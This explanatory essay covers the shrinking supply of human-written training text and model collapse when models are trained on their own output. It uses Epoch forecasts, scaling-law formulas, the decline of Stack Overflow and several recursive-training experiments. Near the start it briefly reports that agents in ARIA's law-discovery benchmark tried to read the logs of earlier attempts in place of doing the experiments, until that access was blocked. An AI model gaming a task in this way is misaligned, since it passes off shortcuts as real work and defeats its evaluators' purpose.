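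These results count against the common claim that language models can only recover laws they have already read. But the scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run, and it didn't penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and ten false ones would have got full marks. AI models did the scoring, although people checked many of the results. And because the rules are secret, outsiders can't judge how strange they are. A rule can be false on Earth and still have a familiar mathematical form. Finding such a rule is closer to choosing from a list than to inventing a concept. ARIA also raises the concern that if models help to build such worlds, the games may unfairly favour the models.

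Albert could also run experiments and see its guesses fail, which talkie and Machina Mirabilis could not do. This may matter as much as the difference in size. In early runs, some agents tried to use this freedom to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, and ARIA had to block access to the logs.

Zahavy's argument still mostly holds after this test, because Albert didn't have to decide what to investigate. ARIA specified that there were laws to find and provided three to six instruments in each world, which already narrowed down the quantities that might matter. In 1907, nobody had asked Einstein to explain why a falling man doesn't feel his own weight. Physicists had known for centuries that everything falls at the same rate, and most of them didn't think this needed explaining.

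## Is the supply of human writing running out?

The makers of vintage models have a fixed amount of text to train on. Developers of current models face a milder version of this problem because the public web is still growing, though slowly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year. If both trends continue, developers will eventually have trained on all the public text worth using.

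Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made the best-known estimate of when developers will run out of public human text. In 2024 it estimated that there were about 300 trillion usable tokens of such text, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032, a period that has now begun.

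### How Epoch counted

The details are in Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised heavily in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl held about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these gives

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

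All three inputs are uncertain, so the estimate comes from repeating the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The median was 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers could use only 10–40% of web text without making their models worse, but they thought training on the same text several times could stretch a dataset by a factor of up to five. Roughly, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and three or four times that is 300 to 400 trillion. The famous figure therefore includes repeated text, and the number of distinct tokens good enough to train on was nearer 100 trillion.

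The largest known datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4 times a year. Four more years at that rate would bring them to 330 trillion, close to the whole stock, which fits the forecast's median date of 2028. The date is sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI has also published a rate of 3.7 times a year, at which datasets would grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in under three years.

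Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs *C* = 6*ND* operations. If the developer uses *r* tokens for each parameter, then *N* = *D*/*r*, and rearranging gives

*D* = √(*Cr*/6).

An influential 2022 study found that training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (*r* ≈ 20) makes the best model for a given amount of compute. Developers often choose a higher ratio, known as overtraining, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Epoch expected fivefold overtraining to bring forward the full use of available human text to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.

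The 2022 version of the forecast wrongly predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that about half of good training data had to come from books, papers and other edited sources, which left only some 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than edited collections, and that repeating data did little harm. The prediction failed because developers learned to use more of the existing web. If the newer forecast is wrong, it will most likely be for the same reason.

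### What had happened by the end of 2026

Developers now rarely publish the size of their datasets, but training compute gives an indirect check on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training, and many of the models used considerably less.

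The table applies the formula to this limit and to two larger training runs. Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in mid-2026. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra.

| Training run | Operations | Tokens at *r* = 20 | Tokens at *r* = 200 | Tokens at *r* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most 2026 Claude models (upper limit) | 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
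| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 129 trillion | 408 trillion |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 183 trillion | 577 trillion |

At 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, a Claude model below the limit could be trained on the 100 trillion or so different tokens without repeating any. People outside the companies can only guess whether the real ratio is in that range. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses about 60 for some of Anthropic's Opus models, which would mean at most 32 trillion tokens. But Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, which corresponds to the last column. Villalobos and colleagues expected the biggest models to be less overtrained than small ones because of the cost.

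These numbers overstate the need for human writing, because some of the compute goes to reinforcement learning and some of the training tokens are synthetic data, code or images. Kaplan also referred only to "most" Claude models, so the largest may well be exceptions.

None of this refutes the forecast. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year from 10²⁷ operations, as Epoch's trend suggests, they will reach 2.5 × 10²⁸ in 2028. That is half of what Villalobos and colleagues expected for that year, but because data needs grow with the square root of compute, the dataset would be only 30% smaller than they forecast. The assumption that a company needs the largest run to be at the frontier does look doubtful. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes Claude's modest training compute to algorithmic progress.

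Progress in pretraining also shows no sign of slowing, though a shortage of useful text should slow it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well 13 of OpenAI's models predicted a held-out dataset after pretraining alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. However, the dataset came from OpenAI's own codebase. Code is unusually easy for machines to generate and check, so a shortage of good prose might not show up in these results at all.

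Models can also improve without predicting human text any better. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the increase.

### Getting more out of the same text

The shortage looks different when written as an equation. A standard scaling law predicts a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, from its number of parameters *N* and the number of different tokens *U* it trains on:

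*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*U*^β.

*E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Researchers fit the other constants to experiments. If *U* is fixed, a developer can still shrink the middle term by enlarging the model, but the last term does not change. Epoch estimated that enlarging models this way could match the gains from a hundredfold increase in compute before it stopped helping.

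Training on the same text more than once can stretch a limited supply. *q0* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found repeated text nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value declined. In their formula, extra passes could become useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues showed that too many passes do cause harm. The small models they trained on 200 million tokens of web text eventually got worse at predicting new text because of overfitting, which means they had fitted the quirks of the training set too closely.

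A newer law, by Lovelace and colleagues, includes that damage. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, write it as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*UR*)^β + *P*(*R* − 1)^δ(*N*/*U*^γ)^κ,

where *R* is the number of passes. The last term vanishes for a single pass. It grows with more passes or a larger model and shrinks with more text. Baron and colleagues found that under this law a developer with a fixed dataset can reach a point where spending more compute on larger models or more passes gives a *worse* result.

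Baron and colleagues and Kim's team used much the same two methods to get more from limited text. The first is weight decay, a routine training technique that keeps a model's weights small and discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was 30 times the usual one. The second is to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions, since each model learns somewhat different things. Together these changes matched the best result of the ordinary method with 5.17 times less data. Training one small model to imitate the group kept most of the benefit of averaging, so the final product needn't be expensive to run. In Baron and colleagues' experiments, loss fell by over 0.15 compared with earlier recipes, a 14% cut in perplexity (*e*^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

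These results don't justify multiplying Epoch's stock by five. Both teams relied mainly on datasets of a few hundred million tokens or fewer, and 18 trillion is about 90,000 times the 200 million in Kim and colleagues' main experiments. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist at larger scales, but they are extrapolating. If compute grows fourfold a year, data needs double each year. With the web growing at 3% a year, even a real fivefold saving would last only about two and a half years before further savings were needed.

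In small models, choosing better text has helped at least as much as repeating it. Patel and Han combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so some of the gain came from having more text. Patel and Han suspect that big models benefit less from strict filtering. A developer who throws away most of the web has to repeat the rest dozens of times, which works worse than keeping some mediocre pages.

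### Text that developers haven't used

Much writing never reaches the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social networks and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Demand grows so fast that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also require training on people's private conversations without their agreement. The data is split among rival companies, so no single developer could easily collect it.

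Images and video add less to the supply than one might expect. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the world's stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and of video at 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. They concluded that this extra data wouldn't prevent a bottleneck. The 30-token figure is fairly arbitrary, though, and a minute of video of someone repairing a bicycle may teach a model things that no amount of text would.

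*AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (AGI-Signal, 2026), a Chinese article on the used-book trade, reports that AI companies are placing orders of between 1,000 and a million books, and that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. These purchases enlarge the archive of human writing available to developers, but only with text that already exists.

Paying people to write makes sense for small amounts of expert material but is hardly practical at the scale pretraining needs. In Villalobos and colleagues' example, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

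There are also local shortages that a worldwide total doesn't show. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. A Chinese developer's model can learn algebra from English pages, but probably not how a county court in Sichuan handles a land dispute.

### Are people writing less in public?

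A developer could have enough text in total and still have nothing recent on a particular subject. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, more than most of the training runs above would need, but most of this was posts and messages on closed platforms. The size of Google's index had stayed roughly constant for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive.

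The clearest decline is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. It received over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 50,000 two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr in *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). AI did not cause all of that fall, since the peak came eight years before ChatGPT. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a smaller decline of 25% in public knowledge sharing on the site.

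Ifanr describes a study of 24,304 active contributors that makes it harder to believe the drop in questions was just a harmless loss of beginners' questions the site had already answered many times. Over the 17 months after ChatGPT's release, the most skilled and reputable users were the most likely to leave, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 19.9% to 25.7%. That share may have risen because the remaining questions were harder. The departure of the experts is more worrying, since they wrote the answers that later programmers and models relied on.

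Programmers now often ask a chatbot for help instead of asking an expert on a public website. They still describe the bug and report whether the fix worked, but the chatbot's maker holds the record, so rival AI companies can't train on it and other programmers can't find it.

Wikipedia's losses so far are mainly in readers. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year. It partly blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. The foundation worries that fewer readers will lead to fewer volunteers and donors, since both start out as readers. This is plausible, but any effect on the number of articles would take years to show.

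AI systems also write a growing share of new online text. The marketing firm Graphite, in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), ran a detector on a sample of English articles from Common Crawl and classed about half of the newest ones as AI-generated. The figure is only a rough estimate, because detectors make mistakes and a person's draft polished with a chatbot falls between the two classes. But growth in the number of web pages no longer shows that people are writing more. Training on AI text also causes problems separate from any shortage.

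### Knowledge collapse

Some economists and social scientists fear that AI could reduce what people know, as well as what they publish. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson models people who can pay to learn from the full range of human ideas, or pay less to learn from an AI system that leaves out the rare ones. Public beliefs in the model are formed from the ideas people sample. When AI-generated content was 20% cheaper, those beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when it had no price advantage.

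That number comes from the model's default settings and doesn't measure any real society. The result rests on the assumption that AI output is narrower than its sources. People in the model can also return to the fuller source when they notice that unusual ideas are valuable, so the damage depends on how quickly they notice. A chatbot that reliably pointed its users to obscure but relevant papers could have the opposite effect.

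The economist Daron Acemoglu, with Dingwen Kong and the computer scientist Asuman Ozdaglar, published a different model in 2026. In it, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. A person who works something out learns about their own case and, as a side effect, adds a little to the shared knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a bug and posts the explanation does both. If an AI agent fixes the bug instead, the programmer gets the private benefit without the work, so they have less reason to make the effort, and the public doesn't get the explanation.

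In the model, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point. Beyond that point, people contribute so little that general knowledge declines and everyone's decisions get worse. This happens only if people sharply reduce their own effort when good advice is available. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut back, although the model's conclusion depends on it. The decline of Stack Overflow fits the mechanism, but it shows only that programmers share less on one site, not that they know less.

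The same paper objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. This is the more important of the two objections for the question of lasting dependence, because the model assumes from the start that AI systems can't replenish the common stock themselves. In software they sometimes could. An agent that finds out why an old call to SciPy fails can publish the explanation as easily as a person can, and the next agent can test it by running the code. But an agent couldn't find out how a council voted if nobody recorded the vote.

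## Why do models get worse when trained on their own output?

Developers who collect new web pages now also collect a lot of text written by AI systems. The next models learn partly from that text and then add more of their own to the web. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "model collapse" to the loss of accuracy or variety that can occur over successive generations of models trained on model output.

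### How rare things disappear

The simplest case is a model that only counts. It reads 1,000 words, records how often each one appears, and then produces 1,000 new words at those rates for the next model to read. Suppose that a word has a true probability of 1/1,000. A single draw misses it with probability 999/1,000, so all 1,000 draws miss it with probability

(999/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

When that happens, the next model gives the word a probability of zero and never produces it, so no later model can learn it.

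The word also has an 18% chance of appearing exactly twice. The next model then uses it at double the original rate, and its chance of vanishing in the following round drops to about 14%. Gains and losses balance, so the word's average frequency over many such chains doesn't change. A rare word can become common again, but one that vanishes never returns, so if the copying goes on long enough, only one word will be left. Each word's chance of being the last one equals its original share, which for this word is one in a thousand.

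Common words last much longer than rare ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that a word that appears λ times in the original data survives *k* generations with probability at least 1 − *e*^(−λ/*k*). A word that appeared ten times therefore has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations, and one that appeared 10,000 times has at least the same chance of surviving 10,000 generations.

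A bigger dataset doesn't protect its rarest items. If a fact appears once in a trillion-token archive, and a counting model produces a copy of the same size, the copy still has a 37% chance of omitting the fact.

Unlike models that only count, real language models give every possible token at least a tiny probability, so a lost word could in principle return. But they also fit their data imperfectly, which causes a different kind of error. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gives the example of data with two separate peaks and a model that can represent only one. The best single curve puts a lot of probability in the valley between the peaks, where there were hardly any data. The next model is then trained on examples from the valley, with nothing to mark them as wrong.

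With unlimited samples, this damage would happen only once, because a one-peaked model can copy one-peaked data perfectly. With limited samples, each generation adds new random losses to the errors it inherits. The training method can add more errors, even when the model is flexible enough to represent the data correctly.

The settings used to generate text also matter. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often, removes rare wording from the text before the next model is trained on it.

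### How a bell curve narrows

The same thing happens to numbers, and here the rate is easy to work out. Suppose the original data follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation draws *M* numbers from the previous curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The new mean is the sample average x̄, and the new variance is

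*s*² = (1/*M*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)².

To compare *s*² with the old variance, the sum can be rewritten as

Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)² − *M*(x̄ − *μ*)².

The first term on the right is *Mσ*² on average. The second is *σ*² on average, because the mean of *M* independent numbers has a variance of *σ*²/*M*. Dividing the difference by *M* gives

E[*s*²] = (1 − 1/*M*)*σ*².

A sample's spread is measured around its own mean, which lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does, so the estimated spread tends to be slightly too narrow. The next generation is fitted to samples from this narrower curve, and the same error narrows it again. After *n* generations of *M* samples each, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*M*)^*n* times the original.

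| Samples per generation | Expected variance left after 100 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.95% |

The mean also drifts, because each sample average differs slightly from the previous mean. With 100 samples per generation, the mean after 100 generations is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started. If many separate chains began with the same data, each would become narrow, but they would settle around different means.

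The standard correction for the bias in *s*² is to divide by *M* − 1 instead of *M*, which keeps the expected variance constant. This doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov et al. and Suresh et al. both prove that the variance in any one chain still goes to zero. To see how, suppose that many gamblers make repeated bets, each of which either adds 50% to the stake or removes 50%, with equal chances. The average over many gamblers never changes, but one win and one loss turn £100 into £75, so almost everyone goes broke while a few get very rich. In the same way, a few chains with enormous variance keep the average up while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks.

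A language model has no single variance to track, but its outputs can still become more alike. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose turning each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring the volume that the vectors span. If a model starts answering different questions with the same phrases, the vectors point in fewer directions and the volume falls towards zero.

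The last row of the table suggests that this mechanism alone is not a major concern. Suresh and colleagues found that the time to collapse grows in proportion to the number of samples, and language models learn from enormous numbers of them. So when real language models deteriorate within ten generations, imperfect fitting and the way the models generate text probably cause more of the damage than the slow narrowing shown in the table.

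### Nine generations of a small language model

In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the vintage model talkie. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower dataset, here a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. The model's perplexity on held-out articles fell from 115 to 34, so it had learned the material well.

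The fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of its training articles. The resulting dataset was as big as the original and became the training data for the next generation. The researchers continued this process to generation nine and ran it five times with different random seeds. Later generations trained either on generated text alone or on generated text plus a new random tenth of the original data each time.

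Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the models were trained without any original text, but performance degraded only slightly when a tenth of that text was kept. *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that perplexity at generation nine was 53 without original data and 37 with it.

After nine rounds of training on machine-written text, the model had a perplexity of 53 on Wikipedia, which is much worse than 34 but still far better than the 115 of a model never fine-tuned on it. "Collapse" seems too strong a word for that, and Shumailov and colleagues conceded in the 2023 version of their paper that fine-tuned language models showed only early signs of collapse.

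Individual outputs could still be very bad. Given a passage about the builders of medieval English church towers, the first fine-tuned model continued with some muddled facts about later churches, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers also tried penalising this kind of repetition because it is common in text from small models. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, so repetition was not the cause of the decline.

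The team also used the first fine-tuned model to score text from the later ones. Over the generations, the models produced more text that was very predictable to the first model, but also more that it would hardly ever have written. They were losing variety and picking up new errors at the same time, as the theory predicts.

Complete collapse did occur in simpler systems. In the 2023 version, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fitted a model of two clusters of points to 1,000 samples of its own output. By generation 50 the clusters had the wrong shape, and by generation 2,000 they had shrunk almost to a point. A model that generated images of handwritten digits was producing something like a blend of all ten by generation 20.

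The language experiment's numbers are hard to apply elsewhere. The models that kept a tenth of the original text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not be the only reason they did better. The models generated their text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it removes unusual wording by design. Each new dataset replaced the old one, an assumption that *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* calls less realistic than letting data accumulate. The researchers chose not to train models from scratch because of the carbon emissions, so the experiment also didn't test what happens when pretraining uses mostly machine-written text.

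### Chains of human learners

People have long learned from one another's output. A child learns a language from adults who learned it the same way, and hears only a small sample of what the language can express. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this iterated learning, in which someone picks up a behaviour by observing a person who also learned it by observation. Human languages have not decayed despite many generations of this, which suggests that copying copies does not always destroy information.

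The usual mathematical model treats a learner as someone who weighs evidence against a prior bias. The learner hears data *d* and considers each possible language *h* according to

*P*(*h*|*d*) ∝ *P*(*d*|*h*) × *P*(*h*),

where *P*(*d*|*h*) is how well the language explains the data and *P*(*h*) is how much the learner favoured it in advance. Imagine learners with a slight preference for regular verbs. A child who has often heard "wring" but never "wrung" fills the gap with "wringed", and the next child hears "wringed" as evidence. The influence of the original speakers fades a little with every generation, but each new learner brings the same preference. In the end the language depends on the preference and hardly at all on where the chain began.

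In some versions of this model, the final mix of languages matches the learners' bias exactly, while in others it exaggerates the bias. Kirby describes one of the exaggerating versions, in which learners choose the single most probable language and a barely detectable preference for regularity has as much effect in the long run as a strong one. The number of examples each learner hears matters more than the strength of the preference, because learners who hear fewer rely on the preference more often.

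Experiments with people show the same drift. In one that Kirby reviews, each participant copied an abstract drawing, and the copy went to the next person. The drawings stayed about equally complex when participants could look at the one they were copying, but became steadily simpler when they had to draw from memory. The researchers measured complexity by the file size of the scanned drawings after compression.

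A language can also become too simple. Kirby and two colleagues taught participants made-up words for 27 scenes of moving coloured shapes. Each participant saw the words for only half of the scenes, then labelled all of them, and those labels were taught to the next participant. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, the languages quickly became degenerate, with one word covering many different scenes. Such a language is very easy to learn but almost useless for identifying a particular scene.

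The remedy is to make people use the language to communicate. If two participants have to tell each other which scene they are looking at, an ambiguous word causes a misunderstanding, so they have a reason to keep useful distinctions. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* describes the general finding from such experiments that languages become easier to learn and more systematic when people both pass them on and use them. The Inuit bow had a similar safeguard, because a bad copy shot poorly.

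### Ten generations with and without a filter

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether language models behave like these human chains. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Generation zero was 50,000 passages from the Pile. Each model trained on these passages and wrote 50,000 new ones, which became the training data for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. The researchers ran each condition five times.

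Their main measure was compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For example, "The nurse sent a letter to her brother" and "The boy threw a ball to his friend" both describe someone passing something to someone else, and both name the giver, the thing and the receiver in that order. A score of 1 would mean similar meanings and similar structures always went together.

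Ordinary model collapse should only lower this score. Iterated learning predicts it will first rise, as exceptions drop out and the rest becomes more systematic, and then fall as useful distinctions disappear too. With LLaMA-2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation three and then fell to 0.31 by generation ten. With Mistral, it rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and then fell to 0.34.

The team then filtered the text between generations. One filter kept a random 70% of the passages. The other kept the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rated highest. The ratings were based on whether a passage could be used to answer questions, was internally consistent and could be summarised faithfully. The table gives the LLaMA-2 results after ten generations.

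| Measure | Human text | Start | No filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 61% | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |
| Different words in use | 31,204 | 28,412 | 14,209 | not given | 22,847 |

Random filtering made almost no difference, so the quality filter must have worked by selecting particular passages and not just by reducing their number. Even with the quality filter, the vocabulary shrank by a fifth and irregular verbs became less common. The model's output also ended up more compositional than human writing, and it isn't obvious that more systematic text is better.

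Without a filter, the losses followed the order the counting example suggests. The rarest quarter of the 50 sentence patterns that Guo and colleagues tracked lost 68% of its diversity, while the most common quarter lost 12%. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Anna who left" disappeared early, but plain subject-verb-object sentences survived. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation. "Went" lasted longer, though by the tenth generation the model was also writing "goed".

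The rise and fall in compositionality is the most original result, but its explanation is less certain than the measurement. The early rise could have happened just because training cleaned up messy web text. To rule this out, the team started another chain from artificial text that was already perfectly regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 is too small to be strong evidence against the cleanup explanation.

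The quality filter is also a debatable stand-in for communication. The larger model never exchanged messages with the smaller one, and a filter that only removed incoherent passages might have had the same effect. Replacing the judge with Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, gave nearly the same score (0.47), so the result at least doesn't depend on the judge and the writer coming from the same family. Guo and colleagues measured compositionality only in English, and they describe the link between model training and iterated learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. Each generation also started again from the original pretrained model, so damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the text. Models trained from scratch on the same text might do worse.

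Nobody had to read the passages, which is the most important detail for dependence. The filter relied on existing human writing, which the judge had learned from, but it needed no new human data. The experiment ran for ten generations with a seven-billion-parameter model, so it can't show how long the filter would keep working.

The mathematical analysis in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also predicts that a chain of learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of getting steadily worse. But it covers only a simplified kind of network, without the nonlinear steps that real language models depend on.

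Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained several code-writing models on their own programs and compared different ways of choosing which programs to keep. Every method left the models below their starting point on programming tests. Choosing programs by fixed outside checks, such as whether they compile, kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but the models still got worse at solving the problems.

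Letting a model judge its own programs sometimes looked good at first. But training changed the model's judgment as well as its code, so its standards could slip as the code got worse. If the model accepts everything it writes, the filter has no effect and the model is again training on all of its own output. In the clearest case Song and colleagues observed, the model gave its own programs increasingly high marks while solving fewer of the test problems.

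## Does model collapse threaten the models people actually build?

In most experiments on model collapse, each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Developers instead keep their old datasets, add newly collected pages and throw out text they judge to be bad, and each of these practices changes the outcome.

### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained chains of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. In some chains, the next model trained only on the new stories, and the models got steadily worse at predicting the original ones. By the eighth generation, one was producing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". In other chains, the next model trained on the new stories and all the earlier ones, and later models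 did as well as the first or slightly better. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment can't show what happens to the rarer and odder things that people write.

The team also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of *d* inputs to noisy data. Suppose that each generation adds *T* examples and that the noise has variance *σ*². The first model's expected squared error is then

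*e* = *σ*²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

Each model labels the next batch of examples, and this adds new noise. If the new batch replaces the old one, every generation adds another *e*, so the error after *n* generations is *ne*. If the old batches stay, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much and adds only *e*/*i*² to the squared error. The total is

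*e*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < (π²/6)*e* ≈ 1.64*e*.

A third possibility is to discard the old data but generate a bigger synthetic dataset each time, to match the size of the accumulated one. The *i*-th generation then adds *e*/*i* to the error, which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Keep everything | Original data's share if kept |
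|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 | 0.1% |

The error stays bounded even though nobody adds human data after the first generation and the original data shrink to a tiny share of the total. To avoid runaway collapse in this setting, a developer needs to keep the original data but doesn't need new human writing. However, the thousandth model is 64% worse than the first, so the developer would have done better to ignore all 999 batches of synthetic data.

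Keeping all the earlier data didn't fully prevent degradation outside language. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

Developers also can't always train on everything they have collected. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. Performance declined slowly. It fell more than when they used all the data, but much less than when they replaced the old data with new data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, argue that this case is the closest to real practice, because the makers of Llama, GPT and Phi reused old datasets and added new web pages. But developers don't have to choose the subset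 at random. They could include the pre-2022 archive every time, which would stop the human share from dwindling.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) object in *SynthSentry* that this advice assumes developers can tell human text from synthetic text. The objection is overstated for old text, since a 2019 crawl contains very little machine writing. But it is a real problem for new text, because a developer who wants to know what people wrote this year has to find it among unlabelled AI output. Their small test found no loss of accuracy from synthetic text, and removing too many suspect documents risked doing harm.

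### One synthetic example in a thousand

The most pessimistic theoretical result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who found that as little as one synthetic example per 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They also study linear regression, but they assume that synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong rule. Let *p* be the synthetic share of the data and *c*² the average squared difference between the answers that the right and wrong rules give. With plenty of data, the fitted rule ends up a fraction *p* of the way from the right rule to the wrong one. In the simplest case, the error is therefore about

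*σ*²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *n* is now the total number of examples. More data shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

If one example in 1,000 is synthetic, the second term is a millionth of *c*². If *σ*² and *c*² are equal, the two terms become equal at a million examples per parameter. Language models train on perhaps 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, so if tokens are loosely comparable to examples, the second term would be negligible. If half the examples were synthetic, the second term would be *c*²/4 and would dominate almost at once. The danger depends much more on the synthetic share and the size of the gap than the famous "one in 1,000" suggests.

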